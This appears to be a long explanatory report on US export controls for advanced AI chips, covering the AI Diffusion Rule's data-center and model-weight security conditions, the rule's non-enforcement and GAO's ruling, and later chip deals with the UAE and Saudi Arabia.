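A holder's data centers had to meet cybersecurity requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. FedRAMP High draws on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog of security controls (NIST 800-53), and BIS added nine more controls from that catalog. An outside assessor accredited by FedRAMP had to attest to compliance every year. FedRAMP has since renamed the High level "class D", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

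BIS also prohibited windows in the core server areas and required either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to install tamper detection for the hardware and software and have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

Data center operators were supposed to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a Entity List company or for the government, military or intelligence service of a bottom-tier country. Cyprus was in that tier, so a literal reading would have denied unescorted access to a former Cypriot civil servant as well as a former Chinese intelligence officer. People who had worked for other companies based in the bottom tier needed extra vetting. Every operator also had to run a program to detect insider threats.

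BIS was just as concerned about business ties with China. A holder had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in the bottom tier. It had to follow US restrictions on outbound investment as if it were a US company. It also had to report joint ventures with companies from the bottom tier and nearly all ownership stakes held by parties there. Ties, including joint research, to military or military-intelligence users as BIS defines them were disqualifying. The program thus required every holder to accept terms like those US officials had negotiated with G42.

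Holders had to screen their customers and make sure nobody used the chips for prohibited purposes. These included work for the military and intelligence services of bottom-tier countries, censorship, arbitrary surveillance and abusive collection of genetic data. The conditions expressly allowed holders to rent chips to some Chinese customers for running finished models, and the White House gave telecommunications and banking as examples of acceptable uses.

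For the weights of the most advanced closed models, BIS required dedicated storage devices that held no other organization's data. Operators had to limit how fast information could leave through any connection that gave access to the weights, even indirectly. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, for example one for asking the model questions. Consider a model whose weights take up one terabyte:

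10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

Almost any ordinary network connection is faster than that, so the rule on narrow interfaces would have applied to nearly all of them.

The operator had to agree on a secure shipping plan with the supplier, check the delivery and report any theft or loss to BIS within 30 days. Twice a year it had to account for its chips at each facility, including chips that had broken down or moved. It also had to keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. The text on chip counts appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, one clause requires a count only of the chips installed in top-tier countries, although the 7% and 25% limits concern the middle tier. The next clause, however, requires a breakdown of computing power everywhere outside the bottom tier.

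The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave operators until 15 January 2026, later than for the rest of the rule, to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, which cover baseline cybersecurity, physical security, protection of model weights and staff vetting. Applicants only had to certify that they would comply by then. BIS could grant the new status as soon as it published the rule, so an operator might have received chips for most of a year before these protections were due. By the end of 2025, a national holder's allowance would already have reached 100,000 H100s.

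### What specialists expected the conditions to stop

BIS never enforced the rule, so specialists could judge the conditions only as written. In *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, CSIS concluded that the program closed the loophole that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in foreign data centers. CSIS thought the only potential loopholes left involved other companies in the middle tier, which might get chips through small orders or licenses under the country quota, though far fewer of them.

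This claim is too strong, because a Chinese company without military or other prohibited ties could still have rented chips in an approved data center to run its models. The conditions also did not rule out renting chips to train smaller models, since the ban on training covered only closed models above the threshold. CSIS's claim that the US government would have seen more of what was going on is better supported, at least for data centers with national status, which had to report their customers.

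The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) questioned whether the cybersecurity baseline suited AI. It found that widely used standards, including NIST 800-53, were not designed for AI training. Chips in a training cluster exchange huge amounts of data, which ordinary security tools may be too slow to inspect. An attacker who gains control of the systems that manage the servers could spread through the whole cluster. The paper also found that existing standards do not adequately protect checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

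The Foundation for American Innovation assessed the standards rather than BIS's rule. It looked at data centers that a single company owns and uses to train frontier models. Holders in the middle tier needed permission for such training, so the gaps would have mattered most in the top tier. The think tank recommended starting from the strictest NIST controls and adapting them to AI. BIS had partly done this, for example by adding rules for model weights, but Supplement No. 10 has no specific provisions for traffic between chips or for the systems that manage servers.

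A more suitable standard was still some way off in 2026. According to the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), NIST released a draft analysis of threats and gaps that August. The draft is voluntary for private companies and is meant to lead to guidelines specific to AI data centers.

The cloud company Oracle thought the baseline demanded too much. Oracle objected in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), written shortly before BIS published the rule, that FedRAMP High was meant for sensitive government data, not commercial data, and that universal status would tie companies to BIS "in perpetuity". Oracle had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but its first objection has some force, because the same baseline applied to a data center running a bank's customer service and to one storing the weights of a frontier model. It could easily have been excessive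 for the first and too weak for the second.

### Good operators and their countries' tiers

If an American and a Saudi company had built identical data centers in Riyadh and both had met every condition, BIS would have let only the American company, which had universal status, store the weights of the most advanced closed models there. To expand into Egypt, the American company would have had to notify BIS, while the Saudi company would have needed a new approval. Better security would not have removed these differences, because they depended on where each company was based.

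The program rated companies, and it was much closer to a real rating than the country tiers were. An identifiable committee decided each application using conditions that applicants could read beforehand. The evidence came from the application, outside assessors and inspections, and an approved company received a definite benefit. A company that failed because of its suppliers or security could change them and apply again, but the country tiers had no comparable procedure.

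Some conditions, however, went beyond good security. The rules on Chinese investment and equipment also measured how far a company had separated itself from China. A country might similarly need to show loyalty to get a better tier, but a company at least knew which ties it had to cut or report. Other criteria gave officials more discretion. For example, they could accept a "credible plan" to respect human rights in place of a good record, and weigh counterintelligence concerns about a company's managers and owners.

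Some of the criteria were outside the company's control. When officials assessed the risk of Chinese influence over an owner, they were supposed to consider relevant security agreements between governments. BIS could also add requirements for national status because of risks it saw in the location. A government could therefore help or harm its companies' chances, but the companies' good conduct could not move the country into the top tier.

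An approved company still depended on governments. If Washington or the host country ended an arrangement between them, BIS could revoke the status of the national holders there, however well they had guarded their chips. It could also stop universal holders from operating in that country.

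## Why was the rule withdrawn, and what was the law afterwards?

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters had to comply with it. Its reasons resembled complaints chip and cloud companies had been making since January. But the announcement did not repeal the rule, which remained legally in force and was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US regulations, a year later.

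### Lost sales

Nvidia called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" that would weaken American competitiveness and add nothing to security. It argued that BIS would be controlling technology already found in gaming PCs. That was mostly wrong, because exporters could ship gaming chips without a license everywhere outside the bottom tier.

Trade associations also opposed the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, which represent chip makers and makers of chip-making tools, complained in a letter to President Biden, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025). The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include AMD, Google, Microsoft and TSMC, warned of disrupted supply chains and lost partners, heise online's *New export restrictions* reports.

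Oracle, writing about a leaked draft, said BIS had shrunk the global chip market for US firms by 80%. It showed no calculation, and the figure is hard to reconcile with where the data centers are. Harithas, using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts more than 75% of AI data center capacity in the United States and the other top-tier countries, where companies based in that tier could buy without limit. That leaves at most about a quarter of the market exposed to quotas, and US firms would have kept part of that. Capacity is not the same as sales, but the difference is too small to explain the gap.

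In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) of SemiAnalysis expected a modest effect on total shipments. They thought large US cloud companies would take over many projects abroad or move them home. But they expected Nvidia to lose sales in the medium term because fewer chips would reach China, and they doubted that Western demand would make up for it. Nvidia therefore had reason to worry about its revenue, though some of the sales it stood to lose were ones BIS was trying to stop.

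The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to BIS in April, it argued that American AI developers could not get enough chips, and that there would not be enough chips and power equipment in the near term to build both at home and overseas. On this view, chips withheld from a country such as Malaysia would be sold in the United States instead. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, as a heavy user of chips and a competitor of Chinese developers.

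### Who would have hit the limits

The quota of about 50,000 H100s looked generous for most countries. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a qualified defense of country tiers published five days before the announcement, points out that most data centers contain far fewer chips, but predicts that India would reach its quota quickly. Patel and colleagues warned that one cloud company could use up a country's whole quota by building a single cluster of 13,000 GB300s, an investment of about $1 billion. Both can be right, because most middle-tier countries had no cluster of that size planned, and those that did would have used up their quota on the first one.

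Malaysia was the extreme case. Harithas reports that its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of it designed for advanced Nvidia chips. Assume that an H100, with its share of the server and network, draws about 1.4 kilowatts:

1,750,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 1.25 million H100s

That is 25 times the country quota. But validated end users had separate allowances, and four operators with national status could have installed that many chips by the end of 2027. The outcome for Malaysia therefore depended on which operators BIS would approve. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there, and an operator that leased mainly to ByteDance owned much of another 415 megawatts. BIS had such arrangements in mind when it wrote the rule.

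The limits on universal status would have affected the American cloud companies very unevenly. Patel and colleagues found that the largest companies all had well over half their computing power in the United States and more than 75% in the top tier, and would stay above both levels for years. They called the rule "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. But Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which according to Harithas would probably have taken it over the 7% limit for a single country. This may help explain why Oracle attacked the rule most fiercely.

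Microsoft still objected. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, from February 2025, it said that customers in the middle tier were no longer confident they could buy the capacity they would need later. A Polish bank choosing a cloud provider for the next decade would have had to guess at a quota for 2028 that BIS had not announced. This uncertainty could do harm even if no one reached a limit, so figures showing that the quotas were roomy in 2025 do not address the objection.

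### Would buyers have gone to China?

Microsoft said the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" and compared it with China's rise in 5G telephone networks. Glueck (2025), the Oracle executive who had earlier written about the leaked draft, predicted in *America Last* that countries short of American chips would turn to Chinese cloud companies and models like DeepSeek's. If Chinese chips were weaker, buyers could use more of them. The worry extended beyond companies with chips or cloud services to sell. *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, also predicted that the rule would lower demand for US-designed chips and give countries an incentive to build computing systems without them.

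The defenders' best reply was that China had little to sell. Harithas, who was critical of the rule in other respects, judged Huawei to be one to two generations behind Nvidia in both chip performance and manufacturing. Anthropic compared how much 16-bit arithmetic the two companies' chips could do for each watt of power:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Watts | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
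| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 (2019) | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia GB200 (2024) | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2024) | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |

Huawei had started slightly ahead and was now at half of Nvidia's level. A buyer could compensate with more chips, as Glueck said, but would use twice the electricity. Huawei would also have had to make those chips, and according to Anthropic only about 20% of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were free of defects. Anthropic added that the software for Chinese chips lagged far behind.

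These figures make a wholesale switch to Chinese suppliers unlikely before 2028, but they are much weaker evidence about the 2030s. The Carnegie Endowment called Chinese competition in cloud services "latent but real" and thought it could surge if the US restricted its own companies too much. Harithas expected a slower shift, in which middle-tier countries would reduce their dependence on Washington by jointly building AI systems good enough for most purposes.

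### Paperwork and guesswork

The rule was long by any count. Nvidia put it at more than 200 pages, Oracle at 168 and Microsoft at 41, which is its length in the Federal Register. Harithas lists 19 certification and policy requirements for a validated end user, and four government departments had to agree to each approval. Glueck also found an apparent mistake. The FedRAMP High security standard has a clause requiring data centers to be in places under US jurisdiction, so no foreign data center complied with it. BIS presumably did not mean to apply this clause to a program for data centers abroad, but it would have had to tell applicants so.

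Most buyers would never have gone through that process, because their orders were small enough to need no license. The rule would have reduced paperwork in the Gulf and Central Asia, where Patel and colleagues note that buyers had previously needed a license for any quantity. It would have increased the burden for large orders in countries such as Poland and Switzerland, and for BIS. Microsoft and Anthropic disagreed about quotas, but both asked the government to give BIS more resources.

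Glueck said that BIS had "picked from thin air" the limits on who could buy what. His best evidence was the list of allies, which shrank from 20 names in the leaked draft to 18 in the final rule. Switzerland and Poland dropped off within weeks, and nobody explained why.

His arithmetic was weaker, because he treated a ceiling as a fixed share. A company with universal status could keep up to 25% of its computing power in the middle tier, with no more than 7% in any one country. He divided 25 by 7 and concluded that such a company could serve only about three and a half of some 143 countries. That is the smallest number of countries in which it could have used its full allowance. It could also have put 1% in each of 25 countries.

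His objection to using percentages at all was stronger. If 80,000 chips in Malaysia are a security risk, adding gaming servers in Texas doesn't reduce that risk, but it would have raised the limit. A percentage makes sense only for BIS's other aim, keeping most of the computing power in the United States.

The rule's defenders agreed with some of this criticism. They thought some limits were too strict for large, well-guarded operators and others too lax for small buyers about whom BIS knew little. Carnegie Endowment called the 7% limit a mistake that would have done little for security, and wanted to drop it. It also wanted to lower the limit for small orders from 1,700 H100s per company to 300, and then double it each year for three years. Anthropic agreed that 1,700 was too many, since it let a buyer spend about $40 million without review. Patel and colleagues expected smugglers to split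 their orders among shell companies, as Huawei had done with other goods.

Two of the proposed fixes would have let countries move between tiers. Anthropic suggested that countries with strong data center security and technology controls should be able to move up. The rule had given countries no such way to earn a place in the top tier. Carnegie advised the government not to specify which reforms it would require, so that it could keep its bargaining leverage. Countries would then know that they could move up but not what they had to do, which is closer to a trade negotiation than to a rating.

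Anthropic asked the administration to keep the rule in force while it made any changes, because Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips ahead of 15 May.

### The announcement of May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the withdrawal in a one-page press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS gave no figures for these claims and did not discuss whether the quotas would have limited anyone. The rule's text never numbered the tiers, so by giving the third reason BIS was conceding that governments had read them as grades, and several had complained.

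Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries, but did not define "trusted." BIS said it would publish a formal repeal and, later, a replacement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* pointed out that BIS gave no timetable and did not indicate what the replacement would contain.

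BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, which the research firm Kharon summarizes:

- Exporters and cloud providers may need a license if they know that a Chinese company's AI model, trained or run on US chips, is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
- Anyone who uses, stores or services Huawei's Ascend chips risks breaking US law, because Huawei probably had them made with US technology and without permission.
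- Exporters should look for 11 warning signs of diversion, such as a delivery address in a residential area, and take seven steps to check a customer.

None of this depended on a country's tier. BIS asked sellers to judge each customer, whereas the rule would have limited what they could send to most countries. The warning about Huawei was also relevant to the argument about Chinese suppliers, because a middle-tier buyer who switched from Nvidia to Huawei would now face a legal risk under US law.

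### In force but not enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule had taken effect on 13 January 2025, and BIS could remove it only by publishing another rule, not by issuing a press release. Until it did so, the written law required a license to send an H100 to Poland unless an exception applied, but BIS had said it would not punish anyone who shipped without a license.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was lawful under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires an agency to send every new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to disapprove the rule. BIS had sent nothing because it did not consider the announcement a rule.

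GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated 12 May, treats the announcement as two separate acts, one of which was the plan to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department argued that it had only begun the repeal process, and GAO agreed. Commerce had not yet taken any of the steps that a repeal requires, so Congress had no repeal to review.

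The other act was the order not to enforce. GAO applied the legal definition of a rule, which is roughly an agency statement with future effect that carries out law or policy. The order came from an agency, applied to every exporter from that day on, and reversed a policy. Commerce replied that the order was not final, citing a test courts use to decide when a private party can sue an agency. GAO considered that test irrelevant to oversight by Congress. It also did not see the order as provisional, because Commerce had not asked for comments or issued a draft, and no further step was due before officials stopped enforcing.

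Commerce's remaining defense was that it had only told its own staff how to use their discretion. The act exempts internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. GAO compared Commerce's action with earlier cases. In one, the Department of Education had suspended penalties for missed student loan payments for a year. That was exempt because the payments remained due, interest accrued, and the penalties would return. In another, a credit union regulator had stopped requiring reports of certain fees, and GAO had found that this changed what outsiders had to do.

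GAO placed the chip order with the second case because BIS had suspended every duty in the AI Diffusion Rule for everyone, along with the license exceptions the rule created, rather than postponing penalties or pursuing the worst offenders first. Commerce had supported this conclusion by telling GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

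GAO concluded that the order could not take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The Congressional Record (2026) printed the decision on 18 May. But GAO cannot compel an agency to enforce anything, and BIS continued as before. Congress could have revived the AI Diffusion Rule by passing a resolution against the order, but the president could have vetoed the resolution.

### What exporters had to do

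The decision left exporters with a legal risk that was hard to estimate. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, because no legally valid act had excused them from complying. The government has five years to bring a case. If a company shipped 2,000 H100s, which is above the limit for small orders, to a Polish buyer in June 2025 without a license, the government could in principle prosecute until June 2030, when a different president will be in office. The company could argue that it had relied on the announcement, and a court might well be sympathetic, but the company would still have faced prosecution.

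A provision called General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to sell, service or otherwise deal with goods they know were exported in violation of the rules. If the shipment to Poland was illegal, a technician who knew this and later repaired the servers could be in trouble too.

For some countries, the written rule was looser than the one BIS applied. The written rule would have let an exporter send 1,000 H100s to an ordinary buyer in Kazakhstan without a license, but the 2023 controls, which remained in place, required one. A careful exporter therefore had to satisfy both sets of rules.

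### The replacement BIS withdrew

In 2025, BIS said it planned to repeal parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and issue a "more streamlined framework". On 26 February 2026, it sent a text called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, as the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) recorded. The government never published the text, so what is known about it comes from the press.

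Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that exporters would need US permission for virtually all AI chip exports, whatever the destination. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* described conditions that increased with the size of the order. The table compares these requirements with those of the AI Diffusion Rule for buyers based in Germany (top tier) and Switzerland (middle tier).

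| Order, in GB300s | Reported draft | AI Diffusion Rule, German buyer | AI Diffusion Rule, Swiss buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Faster review | No license | No license up to about 450 a year, then a license within the country quota |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | Permission to apply, disclosure of business activities, possible US inspections, then a license | No license | License within the quota of 13,200; up to 84,400 for an approved operator |
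| 200,000 or more for one operator in one country | As well as a license, investment in US AI infrastructure and talks between governments | No license | Above every limit |

Reports differ on the conditions for the largest orders. In *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips*, Freifeld (2026) reports for Reuters, from a document the agency had seen, that the draft considered investments *or* security guarantees. Tom's Hardware mentions both. The threshold of 200,000 GB300s equals about 758,000 H100s at the GB300's 4-bit score, or 15 times the old country quota.

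The press reports on the draft mention no tiers. Germany and Switzerland would have faced the same conditions, so Germany would have been treated much less favorably than under the AI Diffusion Rule. Swiss companies would have filed more forms for small orders, but might have been conditionally allowed clusters that the earlier rule had denied them. A government's standing in Washington would still have counted for the biggest orders, but it would have been assessed in private talks, without a public rating.

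It is doubtful that BIS could have run such a system. A year earlier, the Carnegie Endowment had warned that having four departments examine thousands of applications from every country, without a general policy to guide them, would be "a recipe for exporting nothing at all". BIS was already processing licenses more slowly than in previous years.

On 5 March the Commerce Department denied that it was returning to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". People who knew the draft told Freifeld that it also seemed quite burdensome. BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, fifteen days after submitting it, and gave no reason. A former official thought the administration was divided over how to reconcile AI dominance with national security. In Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), an administration official calls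 the discussions preliminary, although BIS had submitted the text for review as a final rule.

Three days later, Commerce said that it would invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" export packages of chips, data storage, models and applications. Approved groups could get priority in license reviews (Kim, 2026, *US to Seek ‘Full-Stack’ AI Export Package Proposals From April 1*). In mid-2026 BIS had not formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, though Miller & Chevalier report that it planned to do so by the end of September. The administration had already exchanged chips for promises from individual governments in the Middle East, and Commerce said in March that it was discussing how to formalize that approach.

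## What did governments promise in return for chips?

After BIS dropped the tiers in May 2025, the Trump administration negotiated chip access with one government at a time. Its two largest deals are with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which had both been in the middle tier. Each government pledged large investments in the United States and promised to protect American technology. In return, the administration agreed to license chip exports to their national AI companies.

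Many of the terms are secret. The governments published fact sheets and short statements, but not the agreements. BIS has not published the security conditions attached to the licenses, and the official accounts do not give the number of chips delivered. The only detailed legal text is a July 2026 BIS rule on the UAE.

### G42, Microsoft and Huawei

The UAE's main AI company is G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42's owners include the ruling family, the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the American investment firm Silver Lake, according to Freifeld in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*. A promise by G42 is therefore hard to tell apart from one by the Emirati state.

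In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reports that G42 agreed to divest from Huawei so that the investment could go ahead. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would fully separate from China.

The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between companies. They consulted both governments and members of Congress while drafting it. Microsoft (2025) calls the agreement binding and says it requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks. Microsoft's account does not give the detailed requirements or name an outside body that could enforce them.

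Microsoft was one of the few companies to get licenses for the UAE under President Biden. They let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in the country. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed another 60,400 A100 equivalents, which Microsoft planned to ship as GB300s. An A100 scores 4,992 TPP, so if Microsoft converts by TPP, the second batch comes to:

60,400 × 4,992 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 19,000 H100s

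### The partnership of May 2025

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, presented the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. Its main project is a data center campus planned to start at one gigawatt and grow to five. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centers. The governments reserved the computing power for large US cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, and said they would tighten checks on customers.

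The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) gives the clearest account of what the UAE promised. The UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion. The agreement supports an earlier Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

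The UAE wanted investment access as well as chips, and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) says the two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. They would also set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the agreement and monitor progress.

None of these documents gives a number of chips. The widely quoted figure of 500,000 a year comes from anonymous sources who described a draft to Bloomberg and Reuters just before the announcement. Under that draft, G42 would receive a fifth of the chips, and American companies building data centers in the UAE would receive the rest. Freifeld's sources said the arrangement would run at least until 2027 and possibly until 2030. They also said the negotiators had left the security requirements and the definition of an advanced chip to a later working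 group. If so, the two sides discussed how many chips the UAE would get before they agreed on the security requirements.

Hawkins and colleagues report that G42 could have bought the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, about four times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed it. This assumes BIS would have approved G42 as a validated end user, with an allowance of 320,000 H100s by 2027. Without that status, G42 would have shared a country quota of about 50,000 with every other large Emirati buyer, and the deal would have allowed it at least 20 times that entire quota.

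The planned campus is larger still, at five gigawatts. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, estimated that this much power could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. At 500,000 chips a year, reaching that number would take five years, so a deal that ended in 2027 would leave two-fifths of the capacity unfilled.

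### Licenses and deliveries

BIS issued the first licenses under the partnership later in 2025, for Nvidia chips worth several billion dollars. It did so after the UAE had committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States, according to press reports that TechInformed summarizes. The administration was evidently releasing chips in installments as the UAE committed money.

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, apparently for each company, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not describe. BIS was still discussing the requirements with them and would monitor compliance.

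The table converts the Emirati figures into H100s, using the GB300's 4-bit score of 60,000 TPP. Using its 8-bit score instead would make the H100 equivalents of the GB300s a third smaller. The two rows for the reported draft assume that every chip would have been a GB300.

| | Chips | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licenses under Biden | 21,500 A100s | 6,800 |
| Microsoft's licenses, September 2025 | 60,400 A100s | 19,000 |
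| G42's license, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 |
| G42's share in the reported draft, 2025 to 2027 | 300,000 GB300s | 1.1 million |
| UAE total in the reported draft, 2025 to 2027 | 1.5 million GB300s | 5.7 million |
| *Withdrawn rule: country quota, 2025 to 2027* | | 49,900 |
| *Withdrawn rule: one approved operator, early 2026* | | 120,000 |
| *Withdrawn rule: one approved operator, 2027* | | 320,000 |

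G42's first large license was much smaller than the May headlines had suggested, at about a third of the company's reported share for a single year. It was also close to what the withdrawn Biden rule would have allowed an approved operator a few weeks later, despite the talk of a break with Biden's policy.

Deliveries took longer. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that the ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed the arrival of the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips in May 2026, a year after the announcement, but it doesn't give the number of chips. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the ambassador expected the campus to have 200 megawatts in 2026, and the embassy now gives a figure of 500. Heim's estimate implies two kilowatts per chip, so G42's 35,000 chips would need only about 70 megawatts.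 Most of the chips for even the first phase would therefore need other approvals.

G42 is also testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. According to the embassy, the system tracks each job on the cluster cryptographically and lets US partners see in real time who is using the chips. If it works as described, it would address a weakness of physical inspections, which can confirm that 35,000 chips are still in Abu Dhabi but may not reveal whether a Chinese company is renting them over the internet. But the system is a pilot run by G42, the company it monitors, and Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official who praised it, called it voluntary.

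### A better grade for the UAE

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a list of partner countries, through *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a final rule in the Federal Register. The move would normally have ended the license requirement for chips, except for buyers based in a D:5 country or Macau.

BIS kept the requirement anyway and exempted only certain recipients:

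- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Any other company in the UAE still needs a license or must ask BIS to add it to the list. For an ordinary Emirati bank that wants its own AI servers, the country's better grade did not change its access to chips. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), contrasts the rule with press coverage that described advanced computing hardware as license-free for the whole country.

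The exempt companies have no limit on the number of chips they can buy, though BIS's separate bans on certain users and uses still apply. BIS had limited G42 to 35,000 GB300s eight months earlier, but now the company could buy as many as Nvidia would sell it.

G42, the UAE's national AI company, got nine months of free access to chips, with an unusual deadline. If G42 and Core42 have not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to stay on the list. BIS does not define the phrase, which could mean moving the headquarters, changing the ownership or both. The difference matters because the owners include the ruling family and a state fund. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports critics' fear that G42 could rent out its computing power to Beijing.

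Under BIS's procedure, companies apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Secretary considers US national security and foreign policy interests case by case, including the applicant's ability to comply and its record. This leaves more to the judgment of one cabinet member than the validated end user program does.

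Some of BIS's reasons for the upgrade concern oversight: the UAE has a working system of export controls, cooperates with US officials on monitoring trade, and hosts a BIS export control officer. BIS also gave reasons unrelated to safeguarding chips, praising the UAE's investments in the United States and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented chip access as a reward for that help. BIS didn't rank its reasons, so another government cannot tell whether good oversight alone would have been enough.

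BIS valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, whereas the White House had put it at $35 billion for 2023. BIS presumably counted pledges, which would mean it rewarded the UAE partly for money it had not yet spent.

BIS added one sentence promising to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. Senator Elizabeth Warren protested at once and demanded testimony from the Secretary of Commerce, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

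The arguments were continuing in November 2026. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that after Jensen Huang stepped down as head of Nvidia, members of Congress renewed their push for several bills on chip exports, which they hoped to attach to the annual defense act. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that Nvidia would probably honor its Gulf contracts, but with more attention to compliance and fewer splashy announcements.

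### Saudi Arabia and Humain

During Trump's visit in May 2025, Saudi Arabia committed to invest $600 billion, which included plans to buy large quantities of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. It launched its own AI company, Humain, the same month. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund backs Humain, which by September 2026 was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

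The US and Saudi governments reached their agreement on AI in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) describes the AI memorandum in one sentence, which says the kingdom gets access to leading American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". When Kelley, a reporter for Nextgov/FCW, asked for more, the White House said no further details were available.

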